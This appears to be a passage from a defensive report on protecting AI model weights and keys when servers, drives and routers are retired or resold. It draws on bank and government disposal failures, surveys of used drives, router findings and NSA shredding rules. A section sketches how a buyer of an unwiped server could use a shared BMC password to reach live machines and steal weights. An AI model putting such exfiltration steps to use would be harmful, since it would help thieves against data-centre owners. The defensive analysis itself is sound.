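Customers later sued. Staub (2021), in *Morgan Stanley ‘ignored industry standards’ in data breach*, reports that their lawyers alleged the bank ended a contract with IBM, which had done this work for years, to save about $100,000. In court, Morgan Stanley identified the moving company as Triple Crown. AnythingIT, which bought devices from Triple Crown, told the trade press that nobody had hired it to destroy data. This matches the SEC's account of the second company.

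### The buyer in Oklahoma

On October 25, 2017, an IT consultant in Oklahoma emailed Morgan Stanley that he had bought hard drives on an online auction site and could access the bank's data on them. He had bought them through another dealer, KruseCom, according to a court filing that Resource Recycling (2021) describes. He suggested that a big financial institution should at least be "getting some kind of verification of data destruction" from its vendors.

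The bank eventually bought his drives back. The customers' lawyers allege that it first asked him to overwrite the data, and that it paid him $40,000 and had him sign a non-disclosure agreement. Morgan Stanley disputed the lawsuit's allegations and told Staub that it had not detected any misuse of client information.

The bank also tried to trace the rest of the equipment. In January 2018 it asked the second company about the 8,000 tapes. The company replied by email that it had sent them for incineration in June 2016, under a different lot number. The bank has no other evidence that the tapes were destroyed.

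In June 2021 Morgan Stanley obtained another 14 drives from a later buyer. Thirteen of them together contained at least 140,000 pieces of customers' personal information. The SEC does not give a number for the consultant's drives, but it reported in September 2022 that the vast majority of the drives from the two data centers were still missing.

The mover made the loss worse by transporting the arrays with their drives still inside. The arrays striped their files, so a buyer needed most of an array's drives, in the right order, to read the data. The bank's rules therefore advised against moving several drives from one array together unless the transport was secure. The mover took whole cabinets, and the second company sold the shelves with the drives still in them. An array had about 19 drives on average, so a buyer of one drive would have had only fragments, but a buyer of a full shelf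 might have had everything. Striping data across an AI server's cache drives likewise gives some protection if the drives leave separately, but almost none if they leave in the server.

Morgan Stanley had a chance to discover the problem sooner. By March 2017 it knew that the mover's records were poor. Two months later, it lowered the mover's risk rating from "Moderate" to "Low."

### The missing branch servers

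The second incident involved small servers in the bank's branches. Like the cache drives in an AI server, they kept local copies of data, in this case pieces of recently opened documents.

These devices could encrypt their data, but Morgan Stanley didn't turn encryption on until 2018. Even then, because of a flaw in the manufacturer's software, the devices encrypted only new or overwritten data, and anything older stayed readable. NIST's warning about data stored before encryption was turned on applies here.

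The bank retired about 500 of the devices in 2019. In February 2020 it noticed that four were missing, and a 2021 inventory of all its past branch devices found another 38 missing. Any of the 42 could have contained unencrypted customer data, and the bank had no complete record of where they had gone.

### Penalties and new duties

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, imposed the first penalty. The OCC's *Consent Order* (2020) criticized the bank for choosing and supervising its vendor poorly, not assessing the risk from subcontractors, and not keeping a proper inventory of customer data on the devices. The OCC also made the bank notify customers about the 2016 incident. About 15 million people received notices, starting in July 2020, nearly three years after the consultant's email.

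| Date | Case | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | OCC penalty | $60 million |
| August 2022 | Customers' class action, final approval | $60 million |
| September 2022 | SEC penalty | $35 million |
| November 2023 | Settlement with six states | $6.5 million |

Together these come to $161.5 million, about 1,600 times the $100,000 that the bank allegedly saved. The *Memorandum of Law in Support of Plaintiffs’ Unopposed Motion for Preliminary Approval* (2021), which set out the class settlement, lists about $7 million more for administration and notifying customers. The settlement also required the bank to pay an outside firm to search for the missing equipment for another 12 months.

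The New Jersey Attorney General's *Security Lapses Affected Personal Information Belonging to More than 755,000 NJ Residents* (2023) gives a much lower number of people affected, 3.37 million. The poor inventory may explain part of the difference, since a company that doesn't know what was on a missing drive has to warn everyone whose data could have been there.

The states' settlement is the most useful of these documents for another company that is writing a disposal contract. Under Florida Attorney General's *Assurance of Voluntary Compliance* (2023), Morgan Stanley has to:

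- destroy data-bearing equipment on its own premises where possible;
- encrypt customer data where feasible, and keep an inventory of hardware by serial number, location and owner;
- assess every disposal contractor each year, including its finances;
- forbid those contractors to resell or donate hardware that contains customer data, and make them pass the bank's security requirements on to their subcontractors.

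These duties and the SEC rules the bank broke cover consumers' personal information. Like the rules that cite the NIST guide, they would probably not apply to a drive holding only model weights.

### Kanagawa's leased drives

Kanagawa Prefecture lost drives that it had leased for a shared file server. It returned them to the leasing company in April 2019, according to the news report *Kanagawa government hard disks swiped, sold online* (2019). The leasing company passed them to Broadlink, a disposal contractor in Tokyo.

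*Erasing Data from Hard Disks and SSDs* (Uehara, 2021, in Japanese) includes a diagram showing that an employee of the contractor then took 18 of the about 500 drives and sold them through an online auction. Each could store 3 terabytes, according to Hayashi's Japanese slides on data leaks from hardware, for a total of 54 terabytes. The first reports mentioned only nine drives and 27 terabytes. The files included tax notices with the names of people and companies.

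The leak came to light after the auction sales. A working group of Japan's interior ministry noted at its first meeting on revising local governments' security guidelines (2019) that the data was still recoverable. A buyer with ordinary recovery software could therefore probably have read it.

The lease required a certificate once the data had been erased, but the prefecture never received one. Members of the working group criticized the lack of a certificate and said the prefecture had not supervised its contractors well enough. Kanagawa apparently let the process continue without the certificate, whereas Morgan Stanley received misleading documents and didn't read them.

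The ministry then told local governments to destroy drives containing important information about residents, either physically or with a magnet. Its guidelines made physical destruction the only accepted method for such drives in systems that use Japan's national ID numbers. The ministry has since reconsidered this, citing the cost and the difficulty of reusing equipment in its explanation of the revised guidelines (2026). For disposals and lease returns in general, the ministry's guidelines as of June 2025 require staff to get permission, make the data unrecoverable and record the date, the person responsible and the method.

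These rules have not ended the problem. In June 2026, Japan's health ministry (2026) warned hospitals about a similar case. A hospital run by the National Hospital Organization had given a system to a waste contractor for disposal. The contractor did not properly shred the system's hard drives, which passed through another company to an online auction with personal information still on them.

### The two chains compared

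| Question | Morgan Stanley, 2016 | Kanagawa, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Who owned the drives? | The bank | The leasing company |
| Who was supposed to arrange the erasure? | The moving company | The leasing company, through a contractor |
| Who checked? | Nobody at the bank | The prefecture did not check adequately |
| What paperwork existed? | Transfer papers presented as certificates of destruction | A required certificate that never arrived |
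| Where did custody break? | The mover sold unwiped drives to an unapproved company | An employee took 18 drives from the contractor |

Morgan Stanley's mover mishandled nearly the whole shipment, so almost any check would have exposed the problem. The Kanagawa theft involved fewer than 4% of the drives, and it could have gone unnoticed if the contractor had processed the rest correctly.

### Which safeguards would have worked

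**Encryption from first use** would have protected the data in both cases if the key had not left with the drives. Morgan Stanley's arrays left with their controllers, so a key stored in a controller would have gone to the buyer too. In Kanagawa the employee sold individual drives, so even storing the key in the server would probably have protected the data. Encryption is also the only one of these safeguards that still works after a drive is stolen.

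**Wiping before removal** would have worked too, if someone had done it properly and checked the result. The lawyers suing Morgan Stanley allege that the bank used a shortcut called the "poor man's wipe," and that both the bank and IBM knew it left data on the equipment. The Japanese ministry also warns in its guidelines that formatting a drive doesn't remove the data.

Matching the serial numbers of outgoing drives against certificates of destruction would have exposed the Morgan Stanley problem early. The certificates stopped soon after the project began, so hundreds of the roughly 1,000 drives that left the data centers would have had no match. In Kanagawa, none of the roughly 500 drives would have had one, because there was no certificate.

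But a serial number on a certificate shows only that someone recorded it, and an employee who steals a drive may also be able to list it as destroyed in the contractor's records. Checking the physical drives just before destruction is more reliable. If an inspector had asked to see 50 of Kanagawa's 500 drives, chosen at random after the theft, the sample would have had about an 85% chance of including at least one of the 18 missing drives. A check of all 500 would have been certain to reveal that drives were missing.

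The serial numbers also have to come from the same label. In early 2017 the mover gave Morgan Stanley a certificate for 61 servers from Weehawken, New Jersey, that did not list the 244 drives inside. The bank asked for a corrected version, but the serial numbers on it didn't match its own records. Each drive had more than one serial number, and the bank and the mover had written down different ones. The drives had already been destroyed by then, so the bank needed information from the manufacturers to confirm that they were its own. Scanning the same barcode at the rack and at the shredder would avoid this mismatch.

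A witness sent to watch the destruction would have stopped the Morgan Stanley sales, because the witness would have seen that the drives weren't being destroyed. In Kanagawa, the witness would also have needed the list of serial numbers, because the employee could have taken the drives before the witness arrived.

A rule that requires a witness is also easy to ignore. Yokohama (2022) required city staff either to have data erased under the city's control or to stay with the equipment from removal until the erasure or destruction was complete. In October 2021, a contractor replaced a school's security cameras and took away the old video recorder without either safeguard. The following January, a person who had bought the recorder at an online auction told the city's education board that it contained footage of a school.

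Morgan Stanley also had strict rules for backup tapes. They required destruction within 24 hours of the tapes' arrival at the vendor, a random check of the destroyed tapes, and a certificate naming the destruction method. The bank did not follow these rules for any of the roughly 40,000 tapes the mover handled in two projects.

The Japanese working group worried that sending someone to watch would take up local government staff's time. In January 2026 a ministry panel on equipment disposal (2026) was still discussing whether staff must also be present when a contractor destroys drives off-site. Its members also asked for clearer instructions on drives that a technician replaces during a repair.

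### What this means for leased AI servers

An AI company that leases its servers is in much the same position as Kanagawa. The Japan Leasing Association's report on leased equipment with storage media (2020), written after the Kanagawa case, explains the usual terms in Japan. The leasing company owns the hardware, but the customer is responsible for erasing its data before returning the equipment. The leasing company doesn't check whether any data is left, and under its standard contract it is not liable for a later leak.

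The customer also can't shred the drives without the leasing company's consent, because that would violate the company's property rights and breach the lease. According to the Japan Leasing Association, its members sell almost all returned computers to second-hand dealers and may already have factored the resale value into the monthly price. The ministry's order to destroy drives therefore conflicted with existing leases, and the association asked local governments to compensate leasing companies for the loss.

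Leases elsewhere may have different terms, but the conflict is likely wherever a leasing company expects to resell the equipment. It is easiest to settle before signing. The association suggests stating in the tender that the customer will destroy the drives, so that the leasing company can include the cost in its price. Under an existing lease, the customer could buy the drives. Those in an eight-GPU server should be affordable, since most of the server's resale value is probably in the GPUs and the leasing company can still sell it with new drives.

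The contract should also specify who erases the data and where. The association found large differences between government contracts. One ministry requires two overwrites before equipment leaves its building, while one local government has the leasing company collect the computers, erase them and send a certificate, which means the leasing company has the data before anyone erases it.

A leasing company can erase equipment before taking it away. For a laptop lease, the city of Koriyama (2025) agreed to a procedure in which the leasing company erases the machines at a site the city provides. The city checks a completion report before the machines leave, and the formal certificate follows later. An AI company could follow the same order and read back the drives itself before releasing the servers.

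The lease needs a separate clause for drives that fail during its term. These drives normally belong to the leasing company too, and whoever holds the support contract may have to return them to the manufacturer. If the leasing company holds that contract, the AI company should make sure it includes media retention (the right to keep failed drives) and extends that right to the customer.

If a lease ends early, the customer still has to erase its data under the association's guidance, but a company that has run out of money may have no staff left to do it. This is another reason to keep the keys to encrypted weights on a separate system.

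A cloud provider's customers have less control over disposal, because the provider chooses the contractor. They can still ask for terms like those the states imposed on Morgan Stanley, including the rules on subcontractors and resale. These terms would have to name model weights and encryption keys.

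## What buyers found on second-hand drives and routers

Morgan Stanley learned that its drives had left its control because a buyer in Oklahoma looked at what was on them. Researchers have been buying used equipment to check for leftover data since late 2000. Between about a tenth and two-thirds of the used drives still held readable data, depending on the sample and on what the researchers counted. Nobody appears to have reported finding model weights this way, but a study of used corporate routers found passwords and network keys, which an AI company's old equipment could also hold.

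### The first survey

Simson Garfinkel and Abhi Shelat, then graduate students at MIT, bought 158 used hard drives over two years. They paid $5 to $30 for each, according to Pope (2003) in *'Sanitized' hard drives prove data trove*. Nisley (2003) explains in *Recovered Memories* that they plugged each drive into an ordinary PC and tried to copy its entire contents into a file. This worked for 129 drives.

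Only 12 of the 129 drives had zeros in every sector, as they would after a proper wipe. Pope reports that 69 had recoverable files and 49 had significant personal information. The owners of 28 drives had made little or no attempt to erase anything, according to MIT News' *MIT researchers uncover mountains of private data on discarded computers*.

Many of the other owners had tried to erase their data. They had formatted roughly 60% of the drives, but the Windows format command of the time only read each block to check that it still worked. The students ran a program that looked for valid credit card numbers and found possible ones on 42 drives. Another program found large numbers of email headers on 66 drives. One drive came from a cash machine in Illinois and held the machine's software and a year of transactions.

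### Later samples

Blancco (2019) bought 159 drives on eBay in the United States, Britain, Germany and Finland, and its partner Ontrack searched them with its own recovery tools. Blancco sells erasure software and Ontrack sells data recovery and destruction, so both benefit from alarming results. They found data on 66 drives (42%). Blancco calls all of it "sensitive", but Resource Recycling describes it as "some type of data" and reports personal information on 25 drives (about 15%). One drive had 5 GB of archived office email from a large travel company.

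Blancco also excluded drives wiped with its own software. This removed some properly wiped drives from the sample, so the 42% figure is probably a little too high for the whole market.

Two other surveys show how much the results depend on which data is counted. Britain's data protection regulator had a forensics firm buy 200 hard drives from online auctions and trade fairs, and the firm found personal data on 11%, according to ITPro's *ICO sounds alarm over second-hand hard drives*. Comparitech reports that a study of drives bought in 2018 found easily recoverable data of any kind on 54% of the American drives and 63% of the British ones.

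There seems to be no independent survey of second-hand drives from 2024 to 2026. The nearest is *Poor Sanitization Practices and Questionable Digital Evidence* (Schneider, Fukami and colleagues, 2025), which extends an earlier paper on recycled chips in USB drives sold as new. The team found old data on 76 of 1,211 cheap drives and on none of 435 expensive ones. The 614 drives from the earlier paper probably account for 75 of those 76, in which case the other 597 cheap drives added only one. The data is also older than the publication date suggests, because Schneider and colleagues bought most of the earlier batch in 2018.

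| Study | Devices examined | Where they came from | Any recoverable data | Personal data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garfinkel and Shelat | 129 working drives | eBay and other sellers of used hardware | 53% | 38% |
| British regulator, in ITPro | 200 drives | Online auctions and trade fairs | Not given | 11% |
| Comparitech | Drives bought in 2018 | United States and Britain | 54% and 63% | Not given |
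| Blancco and Ontrack | 159 drives | eBay, four countries | 42% | 15% |
| Schneider and colleagues | 1,211 cheap USB drives | Sold as new | 6% | Not given |

Ordinary buyers rarely search used drives as thoroughly as these researchers did. In *Security and Privacy with Second-Hand Storage Devices*, Salehzadeh Niksirat, Korka and colleagues (2024) surveyed 46 people who had bought used storage on a Swiss resale site. About 70% had formatted the device and none had used forensic tools. This is less reassuring for an AI company than for someone selling a family computer, because the company's old drives might attract buyers with a reason to search them.

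### What the samples leave out

The researchers mostly bought cheap drives one at a time, often from private individuals or small businesses. Drives from the largest cloud and AI companies rarely reach such sellers, partly because cloud companies usually destroy their old drives. The percentages therefore can't be applied to an AI data center, which might wipe its drives much better than these sellers did or, like Morgan Stanley, no better.

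The samples are also too small to reliably find something rare. If one used drive in a thousand held model weights, a random sample of 159 drives would include none of those drives about 85% of the time (0.999<sup>159</sup>).

Even a researcher who bought such a drive might not notice the weights. Survey teams search for things like photographs, documents and card numbers, and Schneider and colleagues set aside anything that looked like random data. A fragment of a weight file is a long series of numbers with no text or pictures, so researchers could easily set it aside as random data too. A complete file with its name intact would be much easier to spot.

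The surveys may also understate the risk from broken drives. Garfinkel and Shelat could not copy 29 of their 158 drives, and a well-equipped buyer might have repaired some of those.

Equipment from sensitive organizations sometimes appears on the used market. Salehzadeh Niksirat and colleagues mention a fingerprint and iris scanner that had belonged to the US military and that a security researcher bought on eBay. Its memory card held the names, photographs and biometric data of more than 2,000 people.

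### ESET's used routers

The security company ESET found the problem by accident while buying used routers for a test lab. The first router to arrive had belonged to a major Silicon Valley software company and still contained that company's data. *How I (could've) stolen your corporate secrets for $100* (Camp, 2023) describes the larger test that followed.

ESET bought 18 routers: 11 from Juniper, four from Cisco and three from Fortinet. Such devices typically sold for $50 to $150. One was dead, and two were a mirrored pair that ESET counted as one, which left 16. Nine of these (56%) still had a complete configuration, the file of settings a router uses to run its network. Five had no easily readable configuration, apparently because someone had wiped them properly. The remaining two had stronger protection and revealed only network addresses.

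The researchers used only the routers' standard commands and the manufacturers' utilities, and never opened the routers. Wiped routers can still have old configurations on an internal drive or memory card, so a more thorough search might have found more data.

The nine complete configurations contained the following:

| Contents | Configurations, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Enough detail to identify the former owner | 9 |
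| Keys that routers use to recognize each other | 8 |
| Hashed administrator passwords | 8 |
| Connection details for specific applications | 8 |
| VPN credentials | 7 |
| Credentials for joining other networks as a trusted party | 4 |
| Data allowing connections from third parties | 3 |
| Keys for IPsec, a common type of encrypted tunnel | 2 |
| Customer data | 2 |

A VPN is an encrypted connection that lets a remote employee or office join a company's network. A hashed password is a scrambled version of a password that can't be reversed directly, but a computer can test guesses against it and soon find a weak password.

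The sample was only 16 routers, so the true share on the market could plausibly be anywhere from a third to three-quarters. ESET did not connect the routers to any network or try the credentials, so it is unknown how many of the credentials still worked. Camp suspects that many did, because the keys linking one site to another "probably rarely – if ever – change."

The former owners included a data center business, a law firm and a company that managed networks for financial firms. Some had paid to have the routers shredded. One said its router had been stolen but never sent ESET a police report. Three organizations had not replied after months of attempts to reach them. The Silicon Valley company had a team studying the report within a couple of hours on a Friday afternoon.

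According to ESET (2023), criminals were paying an average of about $2,800 for access to a corporate network. A used router that provides such access can therefore be worth many times its price, even to someone with no interest in the company that owned it.

### A key left on an AI company's hardware

Unlike a weight file on a lost drive, a key is valuable only for the access it gives. The routers in the ESET study also served as firewalls and VPN gateways, so they held more secrets than an ordinary switch inside a cluster would. A baseboard management controller (BMC) is more worrying because it can control a whole server.

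Suppose an AI company sells 100 old servers. To save work, its staff gave every BMC in the data center the same administrator password. The contractor wipes the drives correctly but ignores the BMCs, perhaps assuming that they lose their data when unplugged. (Nisley describes a former Morgan Stanley vice president who made the same mistake with a BlackBerry, removing the battery and selling the device on eBay with all its data.) A buyer then reads the password from one BMC's flash.

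With that password, the buyer could log in to a BMC that is still in service, restart its server from software of the buyer's choosing and read any local drive that isn't properly encrypted. To get that far and leave with the weights, the buyer would still need:

1. A way to reach the other BMCs. Operators normally keep these on a separate management network that outsiders can't reach from the internet. The buyer would need a VPN account, an administrator's infected laptop or an accomplice in the building. If the company sold an unwiped VPN gateway in the same batch, that could provide the way in.
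2. Readable weights. If the drive's key comes from a separate key server, that server may refuse to release it to a machine running unfamiliar software.
3. A way to copy a terabyte out of the data center without anyone noticing.

A password on an old switch might let the buyer change the settings of other switches and redirect or copy traffic, but the buyer would still need separate credentials for the storage system. If the weights are encrypted as they cross the network, copying the traffic would not be enough to read them.

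The company can block the path at the start by rotating its keys, which means replacing them so that the old ones stop working. This works even if the BMC or switch is dead, because the company makes all the changes on equipment it keeps. An owner can't do anything comparable for weights, because a stolen copy keeps working.

Changing keys on a fixed schedule helps less than changing them whenever a device is removed. If the company changes its keys every 90 days and a switch leaves at a random time, the key on it stays valid for another 45 days on average. A buyer could easily receive the switch before then.

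The work of changing a shared key depends on how many devices share it. Few switches fail in a year, so changing their shared password after each failure is tedious but feasible. But a cluster of 100,000 GPUs has about 12,500 servers. If 1% of them left each year, one at a time, staff would have to change a shared BMC password on more than 12,000 machines about 125 times. It is much easier to give each BMC its own password from the beginning and cancel that password when the server leaves.

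Even after a company rotates its keys, the old configuration still shows how its network is laid out and which software it uses. Changing a key also doesn't protect files encrypted with the old key if someone has already copied them.

Camp recommends testing the wiping procedure 30 days before a router's support contract expires, while the manufacturer still has to help if something goes wrong. A dead router should go to a shredder, unless the owner is sure all its data is on a removable card or drive and can deal with that part separately.

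### The market for used AI servers in 2026

AI hardware now has dedicated resale markets. Compute Exchange opened one for used H100 and A100 GPUs in July 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026). *The market behind AI hardware*, the home page of another marketplace, Stoa, lists data center operators, brokers, cloud companies and secondary sellers among the sources of supply.

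Tom's Hardware's *IT vendor lists massive $60 million AI supercomputer on eBay* describes a listing for 300 racks of decommissioned equipment with 9,600 A100 GPUs. The seller, Core 4 Solutions, offered free ground shipping, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *AI szuperszámítógépet árulnak az eBay-en* (2026). The price works out to about $6,200 per GPU, including the servers.

Prices elsewhere vary so much that it is hard to say what an old GPU is worth. Stoa shows the larger version of the A100 at $9,490. Standard Mobile Company's *The Rise of Refurbished GPUs* (2026), a reseller's article, put used A100s at $2,800 to $4,500 in April. It also claims that the largest technology companies are retiring clusters barely two years old, though a reseller has an interest in saying that supply is plentiful. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reports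 that five-year-old A100 servers in China had tripled in price, to as much as $82,000, or about $10,000 per GPU if each server has eight.

Nearly new machines are also being resold. Stan (2026) reports in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* that thousands of B300s went up for sale in November after a new US rule. A vendor in Shenzhen said his customers include Russians and Iranians. Owners who sell through dealers therefore have little control over who ends up with the equipment, and those who have to sell quickly may be tempted to rush the wiping.

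It is hard to find out what sellers of AI servers promise about wiping. HardverFokusz.hu lists the eBay cluster's processors, memory and network cards, but doesn't mention drives or data erasure. A promise would be weak evidence anyway, since every seller in Blancco's study said the data was gone.

At eight GPUs per server, the eBay cluster would include 1,200 GPU servers, each normally containing a baseboard management controller (BMC). Any encrypted drives could also leave the data center with their keys, since many companies sell their old hardware in bulk to the highest bidder, as Nisley pointed out in 2003.

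## On-site shredding of drives and memory, and the case for reuse

An owner that destroys its drives inside the building doesn't have to trust a disposal contractor or worry about who might buy the drives. Large cloud companies have done this for years, and the US National Security Agency (NSA) accepts almost no other method for its own drives. But shredding ruins working hardware that has become expensive to replace, and some storage companies argue that owners could safely erase and reuse most of these drives.

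### From the rack to the crusher room

Google has published the most detail about its process. According to a May 2024 description by Google Cloud, the company labels each storage device with a barcode or asset tag and tracks its location and status from purchase to destruction. Metal detectors, cameras and biometric checks help stop people carrying drives off the data center floor. When a drive retires, authorized staff overwrite it with zeros and check in several steps that no data remains. If they can't erase it, they lock it away until they can crush or shred it.

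Google shreds drives in a "crusher room," which it presents as the sixth layer of its physical security. Staff erase the working drives first, so a thief who takes one on the way there gets no data. The dead drives need guarding because they may wait for some time with their data intact.

Data Center Knowledge, a trade publication, reports that robots now erase drives, so fewer people touch each one. Google's *Ten years of data center circularity* says the company wiped over 3 million hard drives in 2024 and reused or resold them, so Data Center Knowledge can't be right that every replaced drive is shredded.

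Google was due to start replacing overwriting with cryptographic erase, which destroys the encryption key instead of the data, in November 2025. In *The future of media sanitization at Google*, Pescitelli (2025), who directs information security for the company's data centers, writes that modern drives have become too large and complex to overwrite. Google also had to destroy many drives each year because they failed its checks after overwriting. Google says it independently verifies that the keys are deleted, but it doesn't explain how.

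AWS's *Data Center Controls* says that Amazon's cloud business classifies drives that store customer data as "Critical" and tracks them in an inventory system. AWS uses techniques from the NIST guide and keeps the drives under its control until it has wiped or destroyed them. That promise is useful, but the NIST guide allows either method, and AWS doesn't give the share of drives that it shreds. "Under its control" could also include a truck or a depot outside the data center.

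At Microsoft, two members of the data center team must supervise any storage device that leaves the secure area, and authorized staff stay with it until it is destroyed. Some equipment must be destroyed on site, depending on its classification. The rest can travel in locked containers with tamper-proof seals, and the recipient counts the devices on arrival. These rules would prevent a loss like that of Kanagawa's 18 drives, unless the two employees colluded.

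According to an unofficial copy of Microsoft's guidelines for "data-bearing devices", failed devices never leave the campus intact. The listed devices include hard disks, solid-state drives, cards that store encryption keys and persistent memory modules, but not GPUs, management controllers or network switches. An AI company that copied the list would have to add the controllers and switches.

These accounts come mostly from the companies themselves. AWS says that outside auditors may test its media disposal, depending on the certification, so a customer with valuable weights should ask whether an auditor has tested it, and at which sites.

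### NSA's rules for classified storage

NSA reissued its rules in February 2026. NSA's *Storage Device Sanitization Manual* (2026) applies to the agency's staff and contractors and covers data from unclassified to top secret. It defines sanitization more strictly than NIST does. The process has to defeat every known recovery technique and leave the device inoperable, so a perfectly erased drive would still fail because it still works. (The definition doesn't quite fit memory modules, which NSA sanitizes by cutting the power and which work perfectly well afterwards.)

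| Device | What NSA accepts |
|---|---|
| Magnetic hard disk | Degaussing and then bending the platters, disintegration, or incineration above 670 °C |
| Hybrid drive (disk and flash together) | Disintegration, incineration above 670 °C, or separating the two and treating each by its own rule |
| Heat-assisted hard disk | Incineration above 670 °C |
| Solid-state drive or flash chip | Disintegration, or incineration above 500 °C |
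| DRAM, SRAM and volatile FPGAs | No power for an hour, including from backup batteries |
| Magnetic RAM and other non-volatile RAM | The same as flash |

For disintegration, staff have to use a model that NSA has tested and listed as meeting its specifications. NSA publishes these lists quarterly, with a separate one for solid-state devices, and can also use them to approve methods that aren't in the manual. Staff should process devices in bulk and mix the debris. The owner then decides, based on the remaining risk, whether the debris still counts as classified. It can go to a recycler only after that decision.

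The Defense Department has a similar rule. Under its security checklist, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *Classified Material Destruction* (2025), overwriting a hard drive does not declassify it. A cleared drive can be reused only inside the classified environment it came from.

NSA's rule for volatile memory lets staff release DRAM that held top secret data once it has been without power for an hour and the owner has declassified it. The manual doesn't mention GPUs or high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but HBM is a kind of DRAM, so the same rule should apply to it. Capacitors can keep a circuit powered after the machine is unplugged, so NSA advises holding down the power button to drain them before taking the machine apart.

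This is probably the best available authority for selling used memory modules and GPUs instead of shredding them, but it doesn't settle the question of slow imprints. The manual treats an image burned into an old monitor as stored data, yet has no similar precaution for DRAM that held the same values for months.

The rule also doesn't clear the whole GPU card, because a flash chip that holds the card's firmware falls under the stricter rule for solid-state devices. That stricter rule also covers the flash in a baseboard management controller. For a classified system, the owner would have to remove and disintegrate every such chip before releasing the board. If staff can't identify a chip, NSA tells them to ask the manufacturer for a statement of volatility.

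### Shredders, furnaces and magnets

A shredder pulls a drive between rotating teeth and tears it apart. The pieces vary in size, and a small circuit board can pass between the teeth with some of its chips intact. A disintegrator cuts the material with spinning knives until the pieces are small enough to fall through a screen.

Incineration needs a suitable furnace. The 670 °C that NSA specifies for hard disks is just above the melting point of aluminum, which many platters are made of. Silicon melts at about 1,414 °C, so a flash chip can survive a 500 °C fire partly intact. Its data is presumably lost, because heat drives the trapped charge out of the cells.

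A hard disk stores each bit as the direction of magnetization in a tiny area of a platter, and a degausser erases the bits with a strong magnetic field. Flash memory stores data as electrons trapped in cells, and the field doesn't remove them, so the flash chips that the San Diego researchers degaussed kept their data.

Some hard disks and solid-state drives look alike from outside and can easily be confused, so NSA tells staff to check the model number. It also warns that server hard disks made after 2012 may be hybrids with flash on their circuit boards, and that degaussing does not erase the flash.

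Degaussing is becoming less useful even for purely magnetic disks. The newest high-capacity disks use a material that resists magnetic change at room temperature, so a laser heats each spot while the drive writes to it. This resistance is probably why the NSA doesn't accept degaussing for these disks. A degausser that an AI company bought ten years ago may not work on any of the company's new storage.

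### What a 2 mm fragment could hold

The best-known fragment size comes from the 2014 edition of NSA's *Policy Manual 9-12*, which required staff to disintegrate solid-state devices into particles with edges of nominally 2 millimeters. The 2026 edition gives no size for solid-state fragments and relies instead on the list of approved machines.

Flash has become much denser since 2014. Suppose a current chip stores 20 gigabits per square millimeter. A 2 mm by 2 mm fragment would then hold 80 gigabits, or 10 GB. That is 1% of this report's 1 TB example model, or about 10 billion one-byte weights.

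| Edge of fragment | Data in its cells | Share of a 1 TB model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 mm | 0.6 GB | 0.06% |
| 1 mm | 2.5 GB | 0.25% |
| 2 mm | 10 GB | 1% |
| 5 mm | 62.5 GB | 6% |

At this density, a chip that stores one terabit is about 7 mm on each side. A coarse shredder that leaves pieces the size of a thumbnail can leave a chip intact, and a recovery laboratory might be able to connect to it and read all 125 GB. Manufacturers also stack several chips in one package. A fragment that would hold 10 GB if it came from a single chip could hold 80 GB if it came from a stack of eight and the layers stayed together.

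The 1% is a maximum, because it assumes that every cell in the fragment holds model weights. A full 7.68 TB drive with one copy of the weights would break into roughly 770 fragments, each holding about 1.3 GB of the weights on average. If the machine shredded a thousand drives together, the thief would have to sort through about 770,000 fragments.

A fragment also can't be read like a chip. A working flash chip has contacts around its edge and circuits that select a row of cells, apply the right voltages and measure the result. A piece from the middle has usually lost some or all of these connections. The thief would have two options, both of them very difficult:

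- Rebuild the connections. This means exposing the broken ends of the wiring in a stack of hundreds of layers, attaching microscopic probes to them and supplying the voltages from outside.
- Measure the charge in each cell directly with a microscope. Researchers have done this with electron microscopes on old chips that had large cells in a single flat layer. In a modern chip the thief would have to strip away one layer after another without disturbing the charge below.

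Most current flash stores at least three bits in a cell, as eight or more levels of charge, so the measurement has to be precise. At three bits per cell, 10 GB takes up about 27 billion cells. An instrument that measured a thousand cells a second would need about ten months to read one fragment.

The thief would then face the same scrambling and error correction as with a whole chip, except that the cut may run through many pages and leave their error-correcting codes incomplete. Finally, the thief would have to work out where in the model the recovered weights belong.

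Nobody appears to have published a recovery of data from a shredded fragment of a modern flash chip. A state laboratory might read a few megabytes, which could be enough to expose an encryption key or a secret document. This matters much less for a model, because a hundredth of the weights can't be used to answer questions. The 2 mm size therefore still looks safe for weights, even though a fragment now holds far more data than it did in 2014. Chips that pass through a shredder whole are a more realistic danger, and staff can find them by checking a sample of the debris.

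### Sierra and other retired supercomputers

Sierra, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, is the closest documented parallel to a large AI cluster that held top-level secrets. It ran classified simulations of nuclear weapons for about seven years. According to the lab, it had 4,320 compute nodes with four NVIDIA V100 GPUs each, or 17,280 GPUs in total.

The laboratory switched Sierra off in October 2025 and took it apart. According to SlashGear's *One Of The US' Most Powerful Supercomputers Is No Longer Operating*, which relies on reporting by WIRED, staff removed the lithium-ion batteries by hand, sent the system boards and processors through industrial shredders and had the flash memory ground to powder. The processors presumably included the GPUs. No public account seems to list any parts the laboratory released for reuse.

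Under NSA's rules, the laboratory could have saved the memory and perhaps the GPUs. But someone would have had to find and remove the flash on thousands of boards to save chips that IBM and NVIDIA no longer make. Shredding whole boards was surely simpler. An AI company retiring newer GPUs would lose much more money by shredding them.

Laboratories have processors shredded to recover metals as well as to protect secrets. Titan, an earlier supercomputer at Oak Ridge, went to a certified recycler, which took the cabinets apart by hand and sorted the contents. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Big Iron Afterlife* (2020) explains that the recycler shredded the circuit boards, CPUs and GPUs to recover gold and other precious metals.

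Oak Ridge National Laboratory also shredded the drives from Alpine, the storage system of its Summit supercomputer, although none of the data was classified. A staff member explained in the laboratory's *Retiring and Shredding the Alpine Storage System* (2024) that the data still belonged to the users and the laboratory had a duty to protect it. The metal went to the laboratory's recycling program, which returns the proceeds to its budget.

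The Summit supercomputer had 32,494 hard drives, which workers removed one at a time, according to Data Center Dynamics' *ORNL shreds 32000 disk drives from Summit supercomputer*. The shredder took about ten seconds per drive, or about 90 hours in total. The whole job took about two months, so removing and tracking the drives probably took longer than shredding them.

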